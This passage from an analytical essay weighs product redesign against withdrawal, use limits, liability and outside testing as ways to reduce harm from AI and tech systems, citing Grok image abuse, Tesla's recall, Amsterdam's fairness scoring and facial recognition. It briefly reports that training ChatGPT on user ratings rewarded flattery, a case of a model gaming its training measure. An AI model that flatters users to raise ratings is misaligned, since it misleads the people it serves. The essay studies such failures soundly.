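The update also made it harder for readers to confirm answers by checking the links. Among correct answers, the share not fully supported by the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Readers who trust every answer were still better off, because more answers were correct.

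Exposure can depend on the product itself. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in spring 2026 that searches had reached an all-time high and that AI Overviews were driving overall growth, according to Search Engine Journal. In Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), he reported that revenue from search and related advertising had grown 19%. Google therefore has a commercial reason to show more AI Overviews, but also a reason to keep them accurate enough that people return. British police similarly ran far more searches after their facial recognition software improved. A company that assumes a redesign won't change exposure may overestimate how much harm it will prevent.

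### When abusers can go elsewhere

A provider that blocks abuse can count the requests it refuses, but some of the people it turns away will try another product. If it stops a share b of the abuse, and a share d of what it stopped moves elsewhere, the total from its former users falls by

fall = b × (1 − d)

Suppose people use an image editor to make 1,000 abusive pictures a day. Its maker stops 900 of them, but the same people make 450 with another product. The total falls to 550, a drop of 45%, although the company can correctly report a drop of 90% on its own product. If the pictures from the other product each do twice as much damage, perhaps because they are more explicit, those 450 do as much harm as 900 of the original ones, and total harm is the same as before.

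Nobody has measured d for Grok. It is probably lower for people who joined a public trend than for those who were already looking for nude pictures of somebody they knew. A move from X to a private website could also make the harm less severe, even if the number of pictures stayed the same.

Any safeguard built into one product is weaker when people can switch to another. A filter on incoming mail can catch a phishing email whichever model wrote it, which is a good reason to put defenses where attackers use a model's output. This works less well for intimate images, because much of the damage is done by publication, before the image can be removed. Defenses outside the product also create work for people who gained nothing from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede.

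They see more promise in monitoring accounts than in judging single requests. One request for a swimsuit picture reveals little, but an account that has submitted photographs of 40 women is easier to judge. The company can suspend such an account or report it to the police. In 2024, though, they found little reliable evidence of how well this worked, because developers published little about it. Alibaba also cannot monitor the copies of Qwen that other people run.

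### When people disagree about what to measure

A redesign needs a measure of success, and people may disagree about which one is right. Selbst and his colleagues say mathematics cannot settle such disagreements, because the right choice depends on how each kind of error affects people. A false positive in a résumé screen means an employer interviews one extra weak candidate, while a false positive in a criminal risk score can keep someone in jail.

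Amsterdam had to choose which fairness measures to equalize across groups because it could not equalize them all, and the makers of a health score have to decide how much weight to give savings relative to illness. Collecting more data will not settle such choices. They can be made by a body with accepted authority, as the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) did when it set the rules for kidney waiting lists. Once that body has decided, people can check whether a redesign carries out the decision, even if they dislike it.

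Other measures mislead even when nobody disputes them. Tesla installed its recall remedy in almost every affected car, but that installation rate doesn't show that drivers paid more attention. Training a model on such a measure makes the problem worse, because it rewards whatever raises the number. Training ChatGPT on users' ratings, for example, rewarded flattery.

Such failures are easier to notice with a second measure that nobody trains on or pays staff to improve. OpenAI could track hospital admissions alongside ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and a company that runs a feed could ask users months later about their time on the platform. These measures are slow and expensive to collect, and a company that rewards staff for improving them will eventually distort them too.

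### The defenders' reply

Supporters of redesign can answer, with good evidence, that most of these failures came from poor or partial repairs. xAI restricted some routes to its image editor and left others open, Tesla left a safer setting switched off, and Amsterdam used a threshold that was much too low. In each case a better option was available, and the technology did not prevent its use. Detroit's stricter 2024 rules also closed a gap in its earlier policy, so a failed first attempt doesn't prove that a second one will fail.

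A defender of redesign can excuse any failure by saying that the company should have changed more. If a feed still harms teenagers after a company changes its ranking, the defender can say that the company should have removed the ranking, and if that fails too, that it should have stopped selling advertisements. The last step would be to shut the product down, which would stop the harm. If all of these steps count as redesign, almost no result could show that redesign had failed, and the claim that redesign can remove harm no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

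A narrower definition avoids this by counting a change as a redesign only if it alters part of a system and the system keeps doing its main job. Some cases are borderline. Detroit's rules on evidence are a safeguard, though they changed detectives' work, not the software. Switching from advertising to subscriptions is outside the definition because it changes the business, even if it leads to a new ranking.

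Defenders of redesign could make their claim easier to test by saying in advance which change they expect to work, what it should reduce and by when. A failure would then count against that repair. It would be only weak evidence about other repairs, but a long series of failures would be a reason to doubt the next one.

The harm also continues while a company makes repeated attempts to remove it. If each attempt takes six months and has a 40% chance of success, removing the harm will take 15 months on average. A company may reasonably keep trying when the harm is a wrong museum date, but if its self-driving car drives past children leaving a bus, the company needs some other protection while its engineers work.

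### Withdrawal, limits, liability and outside testing

Withdrawing a system is the surest way to stop it from doing harm, and it doesn't require knowing what causes the harm. Selbst and his colleagues warn that engineers who begin with a technology never get to ask whether anyone should build it, so an organization may first consider doing without a system when it decides whether to withdraw it. But withdrawal also ends the system's benefits and leaves people with whatever alternatives remain. Amsterdam's applicants went back to caseworkers who had their own biases, and some users of GPT-4o built replacements without ChatGPT's safeguards. Nobody measured whether either group was better off.

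Limits on use reduce exposure to a harm while leaving the rest of the product available. Some limits, such as Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways, are also redesigns, but unlike most repairs they don't require engineers to find the fault first. Cars that stay off freeways cannot enter closed freeway lanes. The same reasoning supported the Austin school district's request that Waymo suspend service during school hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a repair that contains the company's models more tightly during research, but its result is not yet known.

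Liability makes a harmful feature more expensive for its owner, and legal pressure came before several of the changes in the table. Detroit rewrote its rules to settle a lawsuit, and X restricted image editing two days after a British investigation began. This is fairly good evidence that legal pressure leads to redesigns. The evidence that these redesigns reduced harm is much weaker, because most are recent and nobody has published before-and-after counts of the injuries behind the lawsuits.

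It is also unclear who should be held responsible when a user causes the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For an email scam, that might be the email provider, while for Grok's pictures it was surely xAI. They would start by requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, but they admit that this would not be enough.

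Of the four remedies, outside testing has the best comparative evidence, though only on how systems behave. Soon after the first *Gender Shades* audit, the three companies it named had lower error rates for darker-skinned women than two companies it had left out. The comparison is small and not randomized, but the other three remedies lack even an informal control group.

Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the search for misuse because a developer may prefer not to look. A company that discovers its model can help hackers, and cannot prevent it, has to withhold the model or release it knowing the risk. Liability could make companies more reluctant to look if courts punish them mainly for risks they knew about. Outside testers have interests too, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that much of the early evidence on AI and biological weapons came from groups with a few like-minded funders.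 Testers also depend on access. Obermeyer and his colleagues could trace the health score's bias because a hospital gave them its records. Tesla's request for confidentiality, by contrast, has kept outsiders from calculating whether its recall reduced crashes.
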